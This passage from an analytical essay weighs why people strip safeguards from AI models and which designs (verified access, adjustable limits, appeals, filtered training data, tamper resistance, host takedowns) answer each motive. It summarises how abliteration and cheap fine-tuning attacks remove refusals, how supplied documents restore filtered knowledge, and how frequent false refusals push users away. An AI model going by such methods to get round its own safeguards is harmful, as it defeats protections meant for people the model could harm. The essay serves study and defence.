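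Identity checks also conflict with privacy. OpenAI requires a government ID and "know your customer" checks like a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic's programme comes with data retention, whereas Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because no stolen credentials left its own systems.

Anthropic's answer for businesses is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud and, by default, does any human review itself. This could resolve the conflict for a bank, but it doesn't help an independent researcher who has no such infrastructure and would prefer that nobody kept a record.

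An identity check can't prove good intentions, and someone could steal a verified account. Providers therefore add security keys, monitor use, warn that they may withdraw access, and keep some prohibitions for everyone. Anthropic, for example, bans extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. These measures are sensible, but each one makes the official route harder to use, while anyone can download an uncensored model without an identity check. OpenAI once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and told them to apply again.

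### Limits that people can adjust

Many disputed refusals concern taste more than danger. A crime writer may want a bloodier murder scene but have no wish to make phishing emails. Unlike abliteration, an adjustable limit would let her relax the rule on violence and keep every other safeguard. Google's optional filters and the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec already work roughly this way. OpenAI also planned to let verified adults generate erotica, but shelved the plan.

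Adjustable limits also give people some of the choice over their models' values that Hartford thinks they should have, but the provider still sets the outer bounds.

Daybreak has a switch of this kind. In the Codex app, reduced refusals are off until an approved user turns them on. Administrators can restrict the switch to certain staff, and OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse applies whether it is on or off. With one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, each API request gets the standard safeguards unless the developer asks for reduced refusals in that request.

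In the German study of machine guards, workers often left a guard bypassed after the job was done. A safeguard that turns back on after each request avoids this problem because it can't stay off by accident.

It is also more of a nuisance, so people may look for a way to make the looser setting permanent, as Claude Code users did when they saved broad permissions. Auto mode's handling of those permissions shows that a provider can offer choices and still refuse the most careless ones. There are no published figures on how many people loosen an adjustable limit, how far they go, or whether having the choice keeps them from leaving.

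Adjustable limits on sexual content bring back the problem of age checks. A company could avoid the checks by keeping one cautious setting for everybody, but these users already complain about that.

### Reasons, notice and appeals

A provider can make a refusal easier to accept by explaining it, without changing what it refuses. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues were less dissatisfied when the system gave a reason, at least when refusals were few. A programmer who learns that a cybersecurity filter stopped her request can rephrase it or apply for access. If she sees only an error, she may waste an hour looking for a bug.

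Detailed reasons could also help an attacker work out exactly what a filter blocks. A provider can reduce that risk by naming the general category and withholding the precise trigger. An attacker can already see from any visible block that an attempt failed, so the category alone probably gives them little extra help.

Telling users about a safeguard helps much less when the notice is hard to find. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit on AI development, but in the long technical document that accompanied the model, where most customers would never look.

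After the protests, Anthropic pointed users to several ways to contest a block. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a copy of the company's post to developers, lists feedback from inside Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude apps, and an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic says it uses the reports to adjust its filters, but it doesn't say in the post how often appeals succeed or how long they take.

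Even a slow appeal is worth making when the same mistake keeps recurring. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a routine command 20 times a day, and each block wastes three minutes. An appeal that takes five minutes to file and fixes the problem a week later saves an hour a day from then on. But an appeal that slow doesn't help someone who needs a single answer before a deadline.

Letting users appeal mistaken blocks conflicts with privacy, because a company can't easily correct a block without looking at what it blocked. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all traffic to its most powerful models partly to help it find false positives. Giving more privacy to the customers who most object to being watched would therefore make the filters harder to fix.

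Bounty programmes give some people who enjoy breaking safeguards or want to expose their weaknesses a reason to report what they find, though not those who object to the programmes' secrecy rules. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. An earlier bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

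### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

These designs are all meant to give people less reason to remove a safeguard. Developers of open-weight models can also try to make removal less useful. Suppressing a model's refusals gives access only to information the model has already learned, so a model that never learned how to make a biological weapon would provide little help with making one.

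In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They drew up a list of terms from papers on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

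The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but did as well as before on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the safeguard still worked after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering subjects such as virology out of training data has the unusual advantage of hindering only people who want the missing knowledge. It doesn't affect someone who removes refusals in order to write erotica, since their stories don't depend on virology. However, some of the people it hinders are legitimate biologists, and checking their identity cannot restore what the model never learned.

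Both groups can partly make up for the missing information by supplying it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use dangerous material given to them, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped against this, but none of their defences stopped an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The study also used small models, and multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real weapons knowledge.

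Cybersecurity would probably be harder to filter than biology. A model has to understand how software fails to write safe code, so removing that knowledge would make it worse at programming for everyone.

### Training models to resist tampering

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals survive tampering. This has mostly failed so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They tried many settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

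At least one attack succeeded against every model. Each model's worst score for harmful compliance was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hossain and colleagues did not focus on filtered training data, so their findings don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but they do suggest caution about developers' own claims. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have usually confirmed only several hundred.

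A safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps may still offer little protection, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report whether they tested for tampering. The paper found one exception among leading models, gpt-oss, which OpenAI retrained for harmful uses before release to see what an attacker could achieve.

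Sharing altered models also favours the attacker, because it spreads the cost of removing safeguards across many users. If one person spends $50 to alter a model and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is five cents each. Tamper resistance makes removal harder for the first person but hardly affects the rest. Someone who is just annoyed by false refusals can choose a different open-weight model without tamper resistance.

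Stronger resistance may have side effects too. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use one well-known method partly because it had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests. Hardening a model this way could drive away honest users.

### What hosts can do

Since most people who use an uncensored model get it ready-made, the sites that distribute these models could do more about E than the developers can. Hugging Face bans models designed for cyberattacks, but this doesn't settle which uncensored models to remove, because, as Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for cyberattacks. Weidmann said that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

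The model that Hugging Face took down in October had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. The same maker's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users must accept conditions before downloading it. If Hugging Face is deciding what to remove based on marketing, a maker can avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, which makes repackagers a possible target for action. Removing an original model does little once these copies exist. The most prolific maker of originals, huihui-ai, had published 192, and other people had turned them into about 1,800 copies. Action against a few repackagers would reach far more models than action against the makers, most of whom published only one.

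But even if Hugging Face closed all three accounts, nearly 4,000 copies would remain, along with the originals and more than 1,000 other repackagers. One of the three mostly converts ordinary models, so closing it would delete tens of thousands of harmless files. Ollama also hosts copies, and Hugging Face doesn't control it.

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies since 10a Labs collected the data. 10a Labs don't say who removed it. Counting how many of those copies other accounts have since replaced would give a first estimate of how much a takedown achieves.

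Takedowns could work better if false refusals were also reduced. In the earlier example, halving false refusals was enough to keep the hypothetical user only while no ready-made uncensored model was available. Takedowns could make such models unavailable again, but this user would still leave the safeguarded model if refusals stayed as frequent as before. The example also assumed that altering a model takes three hours, but Heretic can do it in minutes. So a host would have to act against the tools as well, and Weidmann is already preparing for that.

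Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees mass distribution of models without them as a different matter. He is probably right that takedowns would reduce casual use. But most casual users are not dangerous, and some would move to paid services. One such service, Abliteration, launched without robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

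Takedowns would also confirm the claim by people like Weidmann that a few companies decide what everyone may use. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow these models.

### Which motives the designs answer

Delay and cost are the most straightforward reasons to address, because automatic checks can reduce delay and cheaper filters can reduce cost. Other people remove safeguards out of curiosity, because they object to them on principle, or because they want to cause harm, and no design removes those motives.

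| Motive for removal | Design that answers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Safe completions, more accurate filters, fallback, appeals | Harmless requests that providers block on purpose as a safety margin |
| Disputed refusals in security and biology | Verified access, or a change in the rule | People who don't qualify or won't identify themselves |
| Disputed refusals of fiction and erotica | Adjustable limits | Requests outside the fixed bounds, and adults who reject age checks |
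| Delay | Automatic checks in place of approval prompts | Actions that still need a person's approval |
| Cost | Cheaper filters | Very short requests in very large numbers |
| Lost capability | Verified access to the strongest model | Everyone who gets the fallback |
| Privacy | Data held by the customer | Individuals and small firms without their own cloud systems |
| Curiosity and fun | Bounties, for some | **Not removed:** a stronger safeguard may be a better puzzle |
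| Objection on principle | Adjustable limits, in small part | **Not removed:** somebody else still sets the bounds |
| Wish to cause harm | None, though filtered training data and takedowns can make removal less useful or harder | **Not removed** |
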